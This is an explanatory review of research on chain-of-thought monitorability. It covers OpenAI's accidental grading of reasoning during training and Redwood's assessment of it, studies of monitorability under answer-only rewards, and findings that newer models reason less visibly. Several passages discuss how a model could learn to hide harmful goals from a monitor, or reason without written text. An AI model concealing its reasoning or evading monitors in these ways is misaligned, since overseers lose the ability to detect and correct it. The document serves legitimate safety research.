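Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because they do not separate thinking from output very strictly. If so, ordinary rewards for good output would also shape the reasoning, and accidental grading may not be the main influence on how much Claude models write down. He expects such training mainly to make a model less inclined to write down thoughts it doesn't need, rather than better at hard tasks without writing.

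### OpenAI's accidental grading

The same review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect grading of the reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found such grading in several. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's findings. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts.

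OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. These disagreed no more often than two graders without access whose prompts were worded slightly differently. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score. Third, it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in experiments, all but one of which used more affected samples than any released model had. The amounts of training tested did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. The company concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

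Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern caused by the news. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the graders marked down only those. That would be 0.1% of the affected 1.5%, or 15 attempts in every million. The model might learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

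Even a tiny share of a very large training run can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected attempts, which OpenAI's comparison could not rule out, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put some pressure on the written reasoning. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or similar warning signs at around 3%. If it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, and the main loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals.

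The review also relies on OpenAI's good faith because some of the supporting evidence is not public. The reviewer writes that the published case would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting.

### Monitorability when only the answer counts

Leaving the chain of thought unscored does not guarantee that it will be easy to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models, Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, through 800 steps of GRPO. The reward covered only accuracy and format. For most of the tests, they added a hint to a question and had a larger model read the chain of thought to judge whether the hint had influenced the response. Their main score is

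share of influenced responses caught × share of uninfluenced responses cleared.

A monitor that catches 70% and clears 80% scores 0.56, while a monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. The table shows how much the score changed with different training questions, averaged over both models.

| Training questions | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
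|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, code, science and instructions | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same without instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, although the method exaggerates this. It measures the early gain by the best result in the first 300 steps, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, and it measures the later change from that peak. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it harder to monitor on code questions and on a test for hidden abilities.

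Training on instruction-following questions improved monitorability most, whether they were used alone or in a mixture. When Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other subjects and then 600 steps on these questions, the best score was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without them. The extra steps may account for some of the difference. Monitorability and ability were only weakly related and sometimes moved in opposite directions, so better monitorability was not just a by-product of greater ability.

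The score also depended on problem difficulty and the length limit. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems but 0.21 after training on hard ones, where correct responses were rare and the reward could do less to make its reasoning consistent. Raising the length limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29 but slightly improved accuracy. This does not contradict the coin experiment, because a limit of 4,096 tokens probably left room for complete sentences, whereas the coin penalty forced the model to abbreviate.

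Xiong and colleagues also give a reason to distrust their score. As it rose, the models' attention to the question increased, while attention from the answer to the reasoning decreased. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint in reasoning that did not determine its answer. To check this, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed too. The score and this test agreed closely on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but agreement varied more for the smaller model.

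Other parts of training can also affect the written reasoning. In a preliminary comparison of two runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a model's reasoning matched its conduct when they trained it without the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy, but not when they trained it with the penalty. The penalty applies to every token, including the chain of thought, so it may explain the difference, but one run of each kind is very little evidence.

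The newest models give researchers more cause for concern. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control as reassuring, because a model that cannot control what it writes should find it hard to deceive a monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Better text prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture make it easier for models to reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

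Outside researchers report similar signs. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the unreleased models it tested.

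### Rewards on the text that may help

If monitorability can decline even without rewards on the reasoning text, a strict ban on such rewards protects it less than it seems to, and may rule out useful rewards. For example, DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model for keeping to one language so that its reasoning would be easier to read. Under the framework, this reward does no harm as long as the model can describe what it is doing in that language.

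In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek-AI applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It applied its safety reward to the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content anywhere in the response. There is a good argument for including the reasoning, since R1's users can read it, and dangerous instructions there could do as much harm as in the answer. But a developer who wants to use the reasoning to detect harmful intentions has a reason not to penalize harmful content there.

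Such a reward may also have some effect on later models, even after the developer stops scoring their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its older models had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Later models learned from those models' transcripts and produced transcripts that further models learned from, down to Mythos Preview.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought more the more information it gives about the model's own output. If an agent might take any of four equally likely actions, reasoning that identifies the action provides two bits of information, while reasoning that could precede any of the four provides none. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model is not learning to satisfy the one that will later check it.

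They tried this on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, text can predict an output without explaining it in terms a person would understand. Yu and colleagues' reward for reasoning that influenced the answer had this weakness.
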